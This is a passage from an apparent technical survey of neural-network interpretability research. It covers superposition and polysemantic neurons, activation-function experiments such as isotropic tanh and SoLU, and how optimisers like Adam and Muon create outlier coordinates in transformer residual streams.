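If the two features' weights on the shared neuron have the same sign, the features interfere, both weights shrink, and usually at least one feature is no longer stored in that neuron. If the signs differ, each feature produces a negative output for the other, which the output ReLU sets to zero, so nothing pushes them apart. Half of all collisions involve opposite signs, so about d²/(4m) neurons should end up with two features.

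For 256 features, the formula gives about 64 shared neurons in a network of 256 neurons, with a similar number left idle, and about four in a network of 4,096. Lecomte and colleagues trained networks across this range, and the counts followed the formula. Getting the expected number below one would take about 16,000 neurons. This complicates a remedy suggested by Elhage and colleagues, who found that the same kind of penalty removed superposition from their toy models.

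It is uncertain how far this carries over to real networks. Sharing a neuron does no harm in this model because only one feature is ever present at a time. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues replied that most unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that someone should test the prediction. If two independent features are each present on 1% of inputs, they coincide on one input in 10,000, so the pressure to separate them would be weak.

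The mechanism also needs negative activations, which ReLU neurons can't produce but the gated neurons in many recent language models can. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that two features could also share a neuron harmlessly if the context made clear which one was present. According to the workshop paper, noise in the neurons' activations can also cause incidental polysemanticity, so the penalty is not essential.

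Because these collisions depend on chance, changing the training might undo them. The preliminary report proposes splitting a shared neuron into two copies, halving their outgoing weights, adding a little noise and training further, in the hope that each copy takes on one feature. It does not settle whether the polysemantic neurons that arose by accident can be identified in a trained network.

### The compressed-computation dispute

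In the absolute-value task, training determined which features the network handled, and it was hard to tell how many functions the network computed. In 2025 Braun and colleagues presented what looked like a clearer case. Their network had 50 ReLU neurons and had to compute ReLU(x) separately for each of 100 sparse features between −1 and 1. A network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average loss of 0.0833 per feature, adjusted for how often features are present. Their network's loss was lower, so it seemed to compute more functions than it had neurons.

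Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a detail of the architecture. The network stored its inputs along 100 random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, and its target was ReLU(x) + x. The residual connection was supposed to supply the x. But random directions overlap slightly, so what it supplied was x − Mx, where the matrix M records those overlaps. The neurons therefore had to produce

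ReLU(x) + Mx,

and the second term mixes the features linearly.

Bhagat and colleagues then varied M directly. With M set to zero, the network did no better than one handling only half the features. A network trained with M lost its advantage as soon as they continued training it without M, so M does more than help training find a good solution. The advantage grew with the size of M up to a point, and the neurons mostly read and wrote along the 50 directions that M amplified most. A hand-built network based only on M also beat the 0.0833 baseline but did not match the trained one, so part of the mechanism remains unexplained. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

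In *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, which left ReLU(x) as the whole target. When they trained with the usual squared error, the network again computed ReLU for only half the features. When they replaced the square with the fourth power, it computed ReLU about equally well for all 100. Every exponent they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

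The exponent matters because sharing replaces a few large errors with many small ones. Twenty errors of 0.3 have a total squared error of 1.8, which is more than the squared error of 1 from a single error of size 1. With fourth powers, the twenty small errors add up to only 0.16, and the single error is still 1.

In the resulting code, each feature has large positive weights, averaging 0.34, on five to seven neurons and weights close to zero on the rest. Each neuron serves 10 to 12 features. To test whether the choice of neurons identifies the feature, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activations that one feature produced onto another feature's neurons. The network's strongest output switched to the second feature in every pair they tested.

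Under the fourth-power loss, a network that handles only half the features has about 28 times the loss of the trained network. A copy of the trained network with only three adjustable numbers (the large weight, the small weight and the scale of the decoder) has about 1.13 times the loss. Replacing the learned sets of neurons with sets designed to overlap as little as possible works equally well. So the network relies on each feature having its own small set of neurons, but it hardly matters which set. Looking for a common theme among the 10 to 12 features on one neuron would therefore be pointless here.

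Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, trained 400 small networks on the same family of tasks and found the same effect of the loss. They compared the interference in each network with the minimum possible for its numbers of features and neurons. Networks trained with fourth powers came within 0.02% of the minimum, while those trained with squared error had 19 to 32 times the minimum. However, random directions also come within 0.05%, so near-minimal interference isn't evidence that training found a clever arrangement.

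*Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks to compute the AND of every pair of features, which is not the task its title refers to. Training produced neurons with simple two-valued weights, but networks with a first layer frozen at random values developed a similar pattern of readouts. Compared with random weights, the learned weights lowered the loss only by a constant factor.

### Features that occur together

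Most of these experiments use independent features, whereas real features come in related groups. Elhage and colleagues found that training usually placed features that occur together at right angles, where they can't interfere, and features that never occur together in opposite directions. With two groups of ten features and only ten dimensions, the network gave each group its own set of nearly perpendicular directions. When there wasn't enough room for this, it placed related features in similar directions, and with even less room, it stored only their sum.

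*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) uses real text instead of artificial data. Each feature stands for one of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding words such as "the", and is on if that word appears in a passage. The network has the same form as the first toy model.

With such data, interference can help. Suppose two words always appear together and are both stored in one dimension with weight 0.71. Each word's reading is then half its own strength plus half the other's, which is exactly right, so interference supplies half of the correct value. The squared weights also add up to 1 rather than the 2 needed for separate dimensions, so weight decay favours this arrangement. For words that only tend to appear together, the readings are less exact, and ReLU removes some of the errors.

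Prieto and colleagues saw this in the trained networks. With 200 dimensions, words formed clusters by meaning, such as sports or proper names. The clusters weakened with 800 dimensions but returned when training included weight decay. The twelve months formed a circle because neighbouring months tend to appear in the same passages, and "Christmas" lay near "December". Researchers have found similar clusters and circles in real language models, and the regular polygons formed by independent features do not explain them. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural overlap from incidental overlap, in which features share space only because there is too little of it.

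Correlations between features also determine which ones overlap. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) trained ten networks from different random starts on each of several datasets, and compared the angles between the same pairs of features in different networks. The correlation between two networks' angles was about 0.17 when the features were independent, and 0.80 to 0.92 when all the features were correlated. Two networks can therefore mix much the same features, although angles can't show whether they also use the same neuron axes.

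### From toy networks to trained models

Toy networks show that ordinary training can store more features than a layer has dimensions, and can compute with neurons that several features share. They don't show how often this happens in a large model, because the result depends on the loss and on the features' sparsity, importance and correlations, all of which the experimenters choose. In a network with 100 features and 50 neurons, the layer served half the features when the loss used an exponent of 2, but shared neurons among all of them when the exponent was 4. Nobody has measured the sparsity, importance and correlations of a language model's features, and language models are trained on a different objective from either of these losses.

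Elhage and colleagues note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of polysemantic neurons rises in later layers. That fits the toy results if later layers represent rarer things, such as floppy ears rather than edges. But accidental collisions or tilted feature directions could also cause this rise.

Shi and colleagues describe a toy model by Liu and colleagues (2025) that predicts loss should fall in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, when nearly all features are in superposition. In open language models, loss fell as a power of width with an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. Liu and colleagues treated each token as a feature and looked at the matrix that turns the residual stream into predictions. A model has far more tokens than residual dimensions, so these features must overlap. The match is therefore better evidence about the residual stream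 than about the MLPs.

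## Experiments that change the activation function or the alignment itself

Some researchers have investigated why a trained network's activity lines up with its neuron axes by changing a suspected cause and observing the effect. They have moved the activation function's special axes, replaced the function with one that has none, trained networks to avoid a particular set of axes, and designed a function that favours activity on single neurons.

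### What alignment could mean

There are three common ways to interpret alignment. The *data-feature* reading is that the world contains separate properties, such as fur or French, and the axes line up with them because they are the right units for describing the data. The *imprint* reading is that the activation function leaves this pattern in the activity whatever the data contain. Noise passing through ReLU is the simplest case, but an imprint could also form gradually through training. The *computational-unit* reading is that the activation function creates the alignment and the network then depends on it. A nonlinearity can act on one feature without disturbing others only if that feature has its own axis, so the network computes along the aligned directions.

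The imprint and computational-unit readings both predict that if the activation function's axes are moved, the activity should follow. But if a network can't use its usual axes, it should perform just as well if alignment is only an imprint, and worse if the axes are units of computation. The data-feature reading predicts that separate features survive any change of activation function, though perhaps in other directions. A mixture is also possible, since the nonlinearity could put a real property of the data on a neuron's axis.

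### Moving the activation function's axes

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Networks normally apply it elementwise, so its special axes are the neuron axes. Bird separated the two with a version of tanh that acts along any chosen directions b₁, b₂, …:

f(x) = Σᵢ tanh(max(0, x·bᵢ)) bᵢ.

A further term corrects for any overlap between the directions. Each direction covers only one side of an axis, so a layer of 24 neurons needs 48 directions to reproduce ordinary tanh, two opposite directions along each of 24 perpendicular axes. Bird tilted these 48 directions away from the neuron axes.

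The networks were autoencoders, which compress an image into a small layer and then rebuild the image from it. To find out where the activation vectors in the small layer pointed, Bird devised the *spotlight resonance method*. It starts with two of the function's special directions, a and b, and turns a "spotlight" through the plane that contains them. If a and b are at right angles, the spotlight at angle θ points along

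u(θ) = a cos θ + b sin θ.

At each angle, Bird counted the share of activation vectors h that satisfied

h·u(θ)/|h| ≥ 0.9,

which means that they lay within about 26 degrees of the spotlight. Bird repeated this for every pair of directions. If the vectors cluster around the axes, the share peaks at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees. If they cluster halfway between the axes, it peaks at 45 degrees and every 90 degrees after that. If they have no relation to the axes, it shows no regular rise and fall.

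The cone is so narrow that in 24 dimensions it would contain fewer than one in a billion randomly chosen directions. In an untrained network with 24 neurons, the counts were very low. After training on handwritten digits, the counts rose and fell in step with the 48 tilted directions, reaching about 90% of the images in some planes. In a network with 10 neurons and 20 tilted directions, Bird also swept the cone through planes between neuron axes and planes between random axes. The neuron axes gave only a small, irregular peak, and the random axes gave no signal.

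Because no activation function came before this layer, tanh could shape its activity only through training. Bird also removed other possible sources of special axes. The random starting weights favoured no direction. Training used plain gradient descent with momentum, because most adaptive optimisers treat the neuron axes differently from other directions. The network was trained to reconstruct images rather than classify them, because a classifier's output layer has a separate neuron for each class.

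These precautions make the central result predictable. Let R be the rotation that carries the neuron axes onto the tilted ones, and let f be ordinary tanh. The tilted function is then Rf(R⁻¹h). If the small layer computes h = Wx + c from the image x, and the next layer multiplies the result by V, the network computes

VRf(R⁻¹(Wx + c)).

The tilted network is equivalent to an ordinary tanh network with weights R⁻¹W and VR. Gradient descent takes equivalent steps in both descriptions, and the same random starting weights are equally likely in both. So if ordinary tanh networks cluster around their neuron axes, the tilted networks must cluster around the tilted ones. The experiment confirms that nothing else in the set-up favoured the neuron axes. But it is not evidence against a special role for neurons, because the tilted axes have the same role here as neurons have in an ordinary network.

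The algebra doesn't predict whether clusters form or where they lie relative to the activation function's special directions. With 25 evenly spread special directions in 24 dimensions, activity clustered away from them in small networks and around them in larger ones. With many more special directions than dimensions, activity clustered around them in some networks and between them in others. An activation function's special directions can therefore influence the activity even when it doesn't cluster around them.

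Clustering also doesn't show that an axis stores a feature. If 90% of digit images lie within 26 degrees of one direction, that direction alone does little to identify the digit. Images of handwritten digits are mostly blank background, so the cluster could largely reflect what they all have in common. Bird offers some preliminary evidence that an axis can have meaning, from a network trained on the CIFAR photographs. Activity along one tilted axis was strongly negative for ships and aeroplanes and positive for frogs and horses, which Bird reads as a contrast between sky or water and woodland. But Bird picked such examples by hand and inferred their meaning from the order of ten classes, which many other descriptions would also fit.

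### An activation function without axes

Tilting the axes can't show whether clusters need special axes in the first place. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, compared ordinary tanh with a rotation-symmetric, or *isotropic*, version:

elementwise tanh: f(x) = (tanh x₁, tanh x₂, …, tanh xₙ)

isotropic tanh: f(x) = tanh(|x|) x/|x|.

The isotropic version changes a vector's length but keeps its direction. The two functions agree along the neuron axes but differ elsewhere. For example, elementwise tanh turns (3, 1) into (1.00, 0.76), moving it from 18 degrees above the horizontal axis to 37 degrees. Isotropic tanh gives (0.95, 0.32), still at 18 degrees. Rotating a vector before or after isotropic tanh gives the same result, so the function has no special axes.

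Single neurons mean very little in an isotropic network, because which neuron stores a given feature depends on how the researcher rotates the layers. In *Isotropic Activation Functions Enable Deindividuated Neurons and Adaptive Topologies*, Bird (2026) rotated two neighbouring layers of a trained isotropic classifier until each neuron in one layer connected to only one neuron in the other. This changed the network's outputs by less than 0.001%, which is consistent with rounding error.

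Bird compared the two kinds of tanh using a second technique, the *privileged-plane projective method*. For each pair of neuron axes, it selects the activation vectors within about 41 degrees of the plane containing both axes and projects them onto that plane. It then overlays the maps for all the planes. Unlike the spotlight method, it preserves the vectors' lengths.

Bird trained five autoencoders with elementwise tanh and five with isotropic tanh on the CIFAR photographs, with 18 neurons in the small layer and everything else identical. With elementwise tanh, the activation vectors gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the neuron axes or the diagonals between them. With isotropic tanh, they stayed in a smooth, continuous cloud. In deeper networks, isotropic tanh also produced some clusters, but not along the axes. Subtracting the average image and rescaling the pixels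 made the beams in the elementwise networks more diffuse but did not remove them, so the beams were not just a product of what the images had in common.

Bird ran the same comparison with Leaky ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and multiplies negative ones by 0.01. The isotropic version again gave smoother activity. The elementwise version produced beams mostly along a single diagonal, on which many neurons rise and fall together. A basis-sensitive test could easily detect this pattern, but it is almost the opposite of a sparse code. When Bird modified Leaky ReLU to treat positive and negative numbers alike, as tanh does, beams along the axes became more common. Bird concludes that a function's symmetry predicts the pattern better than its other properties.

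An activation function can affect the layer before it because training signals travel backwards through the network. Elementwise tanh multiplies each neuron's signal by the slope of tanh at that neuron's weighted sum, which is 1 at 0 and 0.07 at 2. If a signal of (1, 1) arrives when the weighted sums are (0, 2), it becomes (1, 0.07), and the next adjustment lies almost along the first neuron's axis. Isotropic tanh also changes the signal's direction, but the change depends on the length of the activation vector and its angle to the signal, not on the neuron axes.

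The maps are weaker evidence than they look. Bird counted about 2,000 vectors near the planes in the isotropic networks and about 200,000 in the fully trained elementwise ones, and concluded that the great majority of vectors had joined the beams. But a vector on one of the 18 axes lies in 17 of the planes and is counted once for each, so the 200,000 could come from as few as 12,000 images. The method can also miss clusters, because in 18 dimensions a cluster in a random direction has at most a 20% chance of lying close enough to one of the planes to appear on the map. A smooth map from one isotropic network therefore doesn't rule out tight clusters, though if these networks often formed many of them, some should have appeared across so many networks. Bird also judged the patterns by eye, and found that even random noise can leave faint marks along the axes because the planes cross there.

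Isotropic networks also usually reconstructed the images better. Bird plotted the reconstruction errors for five networks of each kind but did not tabulate them, so the comparisons below give only their ranking. "Normalised" means Bird subtracted the average image and rescaled the pixels.

| Images | Function | Which version had the lower error |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR, normalised | tanh | Isotropic, at every width and depth |
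| CIFAR, not normalised | tanh | Often close, with some wins for each |
| MNIST digits, normalised | tanh | Isotropic, except in the widest and deepest network |
| CIFAR, either way | Leaky ReLU | Isotropic had the lowest error at every depth |

This favours the imprint reading, since the networks with the beams usually did worse. But the functions differ in more than symmetry, and the other differences could also affect the errors. For example, if a vector of length 3 is spread equally over 18 neurons, elementwise tanh shortens it to 2.6 and isotropic tanh to 1.0. Rebuilding an image also rewards a network for keeping every detail, whereas many other tasks require it to discard some. Bird calls the isotropic functions placeholders and warns that the advantage may not extend to transformers.

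The results also do not settle whether the computational-unit reading is correct. They show that a network can work without special axes if its activation function has none, but a network with an elementwise function might still depend on its axes.

### Training networks to avoid a set of axes

Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, tested this dependence by changing the alignment while keeping the activation function. They took one network that classifies the CIFAR-10 photographs as a reference and trained others to classify the same photographs while either matching or avoiding its axes at a chosen layer. They measured the match with the soft-matching score, which pairs single neurons and doesn't allow rotation. A network that contained all the reference network's information could therefore still score low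 if its neurons divided that information differently.

Srivastava and colleagues trained 180 networks for 20 epochs (passes through the training images), 100 with the AlexNet architecture and 80 with the smaller MyrtleCNN. At every layer, the networks that matched the reference were more accurate than those that avoided it (p < 0.0001, ten networks per group). The gap was larger in deeper layers. They conclude that privileged axes help networks with nonlinear activation functions perform their tasks.

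This result directly challenges the imprint reading, under which one set of axes should do as well as another. But the networks that matched the reference also had a trained network to imitate, which could have helped them whatever its axes were. Those that avoided it may have lost useful information, since the easiest way to differ from a good network may be to respond less usefully. The published abstract doesn't compare either group with networks trained on classification alone, so the gap could exist because matching helped, avoidance hurt, or both. It also gives no accuracies, and a small p-value doesn't show that the difference was large.

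A rotated copy of the reference would make a better control. Researchers could train one group of networks to match the reference's weighted sums before the activation function, and another to match a randomly rotated copy of those sums. Both targets would contain the same information and distances between images, so a difference in accuracy would have to come from the axes.

Even that experiment would not fully separate the computational-unit reading from the data-feature reading. If the reference network's neurons store real properties of the photographs, avoiding them could do harm for that reason alone. The gap could also have grown with depth because deeper layers are closer to the classifier's output layer, which gives each class its own neuron.

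### An activation function that favours single neurons

Language models have had an experiment of this kind too, with a practical aim. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to make MLP neurons monosemantic by changing the activation function. Their function, called SoLU, multiplies each neuron's weighted sum by its share of an exponential total:

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ × e^(xᵢ) / (e^(x₁) + e^(x₂) + …).

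SoLU privileges the neuron axes, even though it is not elementwise and every output depends on all the neurons. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have length 2. SoLU turns the first into (1.42, 0, 0, 0), which keeps 71% of the length, and the second into (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), which keeps 25%. A network with SoLU can therefore pass on a strong signal more easily through one neuron than through several.

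On its own, SoLU made neurons seem much easier to interpret, but the models performed only about as well as ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations to a standard spread, removed this loss in performance. Models of up to about 50 billion parameters then performed like ordinary ones between 5% smaller and 5% larger.

Elhage and colleagues tested whether neurons were easier to interpret in SoLU models than in ordinary models. They compared SoLU models of five sizes with ordinary models, using 60 neurons from each. For each neuron, an evaluator saw about 20 passages on which it was strongly active and had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. The evaluators were members of the research team, but they did not know which model a neuron came from.

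In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found a rule for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones, a gap too large to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%, a difference of five neurons out of 60, which could easily be chance. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but without SoLU scored about halfway between the SoLU and ordinary models, so SoLU may not explain the whole gain.

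Some of the neurons were very specific. Three responded to the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and another responded to numbers that counted people. In a one-layer model, a neuron that was active on base64 text (a way of writing data as strings of letters and digits) also raised the probability of mixed-case strings typical of such text. Checking a neuron's effect on the output is useful because it doesn't depend on the passages that suggested the interpretation.

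Unfortunately, LayerNorm can undo what SoLU was meant to do. Dividing all the activations by the same number has no effect on LayerNorm's output, so the total in SoLU's formula drops out:

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x₁e^(x₁), x₂e^(x₂), …).

If a feature is spread over many neurons, SoLU shrinks their activations, and LayerNorm then enlarges them again before the next layer receives them. Elhage and colleagues found theoretical and empirical evidence that SoLU hides some features in this way instead of removing them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* explains that the neurons with small activations remain polysemantic. An evaluator who looks only at strong activations before LayerNorm would mostly miss this.

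Dividing by the total also changes which passages rank as a neuron's strongest in the evaluation, because a passage that activates many neurons has a larger total, but it does not change the model's output. Some of the improvement could therefore come from how the researchers measured the activations rather than from how the model used its neurons. LayerNorm does not cancel the exponential factor e^(xᵢ), however, and this factor does favour large activations on single neurons.

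Elhage and colleagues regard the results as moderate evidence for superposition. If the models had few enough features to give each its own neuron, discouraging spread-out activity should have hurt performance little, and restoring it should not have helped so much. But they added LayerNorm because it can also make training easier, so the recovery in performance is not conclusive. They have since become more pessimistic about their measure of interpretability, because a neuron that seems monosemantic from its strongest activations may not be, as in their toy networks. This is especially a risk when the architecture encourages strong activations to have a single meaning.

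Models that perform similarly can still work differently. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) used a linear map to join layers of one model to layers of another, and found differences between models with SoLU and models with GeLU, a common smooth relative of ReLU, that ordinary performance tests did not easily show.

*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) calls SoLU models uncommon and notes that one method for explaining their neurons fails on more complex neurons in later layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the hidden features as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example by training it with most of its weights set to zero, because constraining one layer's activations leaves the network other ways to store features in superposition.

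## Experiments that change the optimiser or rotate the residual stream

The residual stream is a good place to test whether training alone can make some axes special, because no activation function acts on its coordinates and rotating the stream and the weights together leaves the model's function unchanged. If training also did not favour any axes, each feature would lie in an arbitrary direction and typically contribute about 1/√d of its strength to each of the stream's d coordinates. With 1,280 coordinates, that is about 3%, so no coordinate should stand out.

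Tim Dettmers, who works on running large models at low numerical precision, found that some coordinates in real models have values up to 20 times larger than any other. These *outlier coordinates* interfere with rounding activations to a few levels, which companies often do to save memory. One huge value stretches the scale so far that most of the others round to nearly the same number. Much of the later research on outliers therefore comes from people who want to remove them.

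### Ruling out the architecture

In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. They counted a coordinate as an outlier if its absolute value exceeded 6 at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers.

Because that threshold was arbitrary, they also measured kurtosis across the 1,280 coordinates of each activation vector and averaged it over many tokens. The coordinates of a randomly oriented vector look like draws from a Gaussian, so their kurtosis should be about 3. A single outlier can raise it far above that. If 1,279 coordinates are Gaussian with a variance of 1 and the last is 20, the kurtosis is about 74. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. The model's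 kurtosis was far above 3, and randomly rotating the same activations reduced it to almost exactly 3. So the axes were special, though either many coordinates or just a few could have caused the high kurtosis.

The first suspect was LayerNorm, because it subtracts the average of the coordinates and gives each coordinate its own learned scale, and both steps depend on the axes. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with

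x → αx/RMS(x),

where RMS(x) is the root mean square of the coordinates and α is a single learned number. The new model performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was, if anything, higher.

The second possible cause was rounding error. Computers lose digits when they add large and small numbers, so keeping large values in their own coordinates might help the model. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the finished model, changing every weight matrix to match, and its loss hardly changed. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. One used the same rotation every time a layer read from the stream and its inverse every time a layer wrote to it. The other used a different rotation for each read and write. Both models performed essentially as well as the original, and the stream's kurtosis was almost exactly 3 in both.

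In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers read, with tails about as heavy as in the ordinary model. This is expected mathematically, because in those coordinates the model is an ordinary transformer, apart from rounding error. The model with independent rotations is more informative because its layers share no set of axes. Its tails were only slightly heavy, even in the coordinates that each layer read. Large outliers therefore seem to arise when many layers use the same axes, and the model can work without them.

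This left the optimiser as the most likely cause. Nearly all language models at the time used Adam, which adjusts the step size separately for each weight. Elhage and colleagues concluded only tentatively that Adam was the cause, because they had not tried another optimiser.

### How Adam singles out the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights by −ηg, where g is the gradient of the loss and η is the learning rate. Rotating the gradient rotates this step in the same way, so, as with Bird's tilted activation functions, training from rotated starting weights produces the same network, rotated. If the random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction and the architecture has no special axes, every rotated version of the trained network is equally likely, so the outliers are no more likely to lie along the stream's own axes than along any other directions.

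Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, m for the gradient and v for its square. Leaving out a small constant, it changes each weight by

−η m/√v.

On Adam's first step, m/√v is +1 or −1 for every weight with a nonzero gradient. If the gradient is (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1), whereas SGD moves along (3, 1). If we rotate the gradient 45 degrees anticlockwise, it becomes (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotating this step back to the original axes gives the direction (1, 0), which is 45 degrees from the step Adam took without the rotation. The two steps differ only because of the choice of axes.

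Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves which optimisers behave the same way when the coordinates are rotated. SGD does, with or without momentum (a running average of past gradients), and so does a version of Adam that shares one value of v among all the weights. Adam and several of its relatives, including RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor, don't.

Singh tested this on small transformers trained to do modular addition. Attention, which moves information between tokens, uses its query and key weight matrices to decide which tokens are relevant. Rotating both together leaves the model's outputs unchanged. Singh trained pairs of models that started out differing only by such a rotation, using the same data in the same order. Under SGD, the two models drifted apart no more than rounding error would explain. Under Adam, they separated on the first step, and by the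 end of training the products of their query and key matrices differed by 56%.

These axes are inside attention rather than in the residual stream, but the experiment shows directly that Adam's results depend on the choice of axes. Breaking the symmetry makes special axes possible, but it doesn't explain why a few outlier coordinates become 20 times larger than the rest.

Adam does benefit from the usual axes in another way. In *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions*, Maes, Mitliagkas and colleagues (2024) ran Adam in a randomly rotated version of a model's full weight space. This slowed the training of a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model by 16% and that of a small vision transformer by 96%. But these rotations mix weights from different layers, which makes Adam's step sizes more uniform. Rotating only the weights that lead into the same neuron did no noticeable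 harm. The slowdown is therefore compatible with Elhage and colleagues' finding that rotating the residual stream does no harm.

### Replacing Adam

Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained the same 130-million-parameter GPT-2 model with different optimisers. The mean kurtosis was 140 with Adam and 70 with RMSProp, compared with 5 for SGD with momentum and 3.2 for SGD without it. The SGD models trained for eight times as long. The one with momentum reached a lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error) than the Adam model, 25.3 against 26.6, so poor training does not explain its lack of outliers.

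A 12-million-parameter model trained on synthetic children's stories shows the same contrast. Its excess kurtosis passed 100 under Adam and stayed near zero under SGD with momentum, although SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

Kaul and colleagues then built OrthoAdam, which is meant to keep Adam's speed without favouring the weights' own axes. It applies a fixed random rotation to each gradient, calculates Adam's step in those coordinates and rotates the step back. In a 1.4-billion-parameter model, kurtosis fell from 1,657 to 3.1 while perplexity stayed about the same (13.4 before, 13.3 after).

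That figure is for the first token of each text, where outliers are most extreme, and OrthoAdam was not the only change. Attention normally uses a function called softmax, which makes the shares of attention that a token gives to itself and earlier tokens add up to 1. When nothing relevant is available, much of the attention goes to the first token. Kaul and colleagues changed softmax so that the shares could add up to less than 1. They tested the two changes separately in smaller models:

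| Model with 130 million parameters | Change | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 515 | 142 |
| GPT-2 | Softmax only | 175 | 144 |
| GPT-2 | OrthoAdam only | 446 | 20 |
| GPT-2 | Both | 10 | 7 |
| Llama 2 | None | 435 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Softmax only | 208 | 181 |
| Llama 2 | OrthoAdam only | 436 | 170 |
| Llama 2 | Both | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, the new softmax mainly reduced the first token's outliers, and OrthoAdam mainly reduced the others. In Llama 2, OrthoAdam alone did not reduce the outliers. An optimiser that fully scrambled the axes should not produce outliers along them with either softmax, so something else in the set-up presumably still treated some coordinates differently from others.

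Normalisation can also produce outliers. All the models in the table used a single scale for the whole vector. When Kaul and colleagues gave each coordinate its own learned scale, kurtosis rose to 381, even with OrthoAdam and the new softmax. Elhage and colleagues had found that outliers still appeared under Adam after these scales were removed. Together, these results suggest that Adam and separate scales can each produce outliers without the other.

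Adam is an important cause of large outliers, but its effect depends on the architecture. In *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, He, Noci and colleagues (2024) found outliers with every kind of normalisation they tried, including one with no learned scales. They then removed the normalisation layers and made other changes to keep training stable, while still using a standard version of Adam. In models with 1.2 billion parameters, these changes lowered kurtosis by up to four orders of magnitude, and perplexity was 13.9 with or without normalisation.

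### Muon and other newer optimisers

Muon, an optimiser introduced in 2024, updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix stretches vectors by different amounts in different directions. Muon takes a running average of the gradient matrix, keeps its directions and makes the stretches equal. Rotating the matrix rotates these directions with it, so Singh's proof also covers Muon. According to *Muon as a Residual Connection* (2026), developers have used Muon to train large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V4.

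*Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested it in models with 1.4 billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens. Some had a single scale in the normalisation, and some had extra learned matrices next to the token embeddings.

| Optimiser | Single scale | Extra matrices | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | No | No | 1,819 |
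| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | No | No | 1,575 |
| Muon throughout | No | No | 361 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | No | Yes | 703 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Yes | No | 67 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | Yes | Yes | 0.04 |

Most of the outliers remained even when Adam was used only for the embeddings. Developers typically combine Muon with Adam in this way, according to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), so a model trained with Muon may still have special residual axes. Park and colleagues did not test Adam with both architectural changes, so we can't tell from the last row how much of the improvement came from Muon.

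The model in the last row averaged 41.4 on ten benchmarks, against 41.5 for the Adam model. A version trained on a trillion tokens also stayed free of outliers. *TWEO* (2026) reached a similar result by adding a loss term that penalises extreme values, which reduced outliers from more than 10,000 to below 20 with comparable performance.

Whether an optimiser respects rotation doesn't reliably predict the size of the outliers. *Beyond Outliers* (Vlassis, Ashkboos and colleagues, 2025) compared six optimisers by the ratio of the largest coordinate to the median one. Muon had the lowest ratio, but Shampoo had the highest, even though Singh proves that it respects rotation too. Higher learning rates raised the ratio with every optimiser. In fine-tuning, *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026) found lower kurtosis with Muon than with Adam on only four of eight tasks.

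Together, the experiments show that axes can become statistically special without an elementwise nonlinearity acting on them, and that a model can perform just as well without such axes. The idea that alignment reflects features in the data does not explain this pattern, since changing the optimiser can remove it while the data stay the same. In an MLP, Adam and the activation function favour the same axes, so a basis-sensitive test on the neurons of an ordinary language model can pick up the effects of both.

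### Whether outlier coordinates carry features

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates carry no meaningful feature, because the same coordinates are large whatever the input. But a coordinate can be useful to a model even if it carries little information about the input. Puccetti and colleagues (2022), in *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency*, confirmed earlier findings that removing a few outlier coordinates badly disrupts the language models BERT and RoBERTa.

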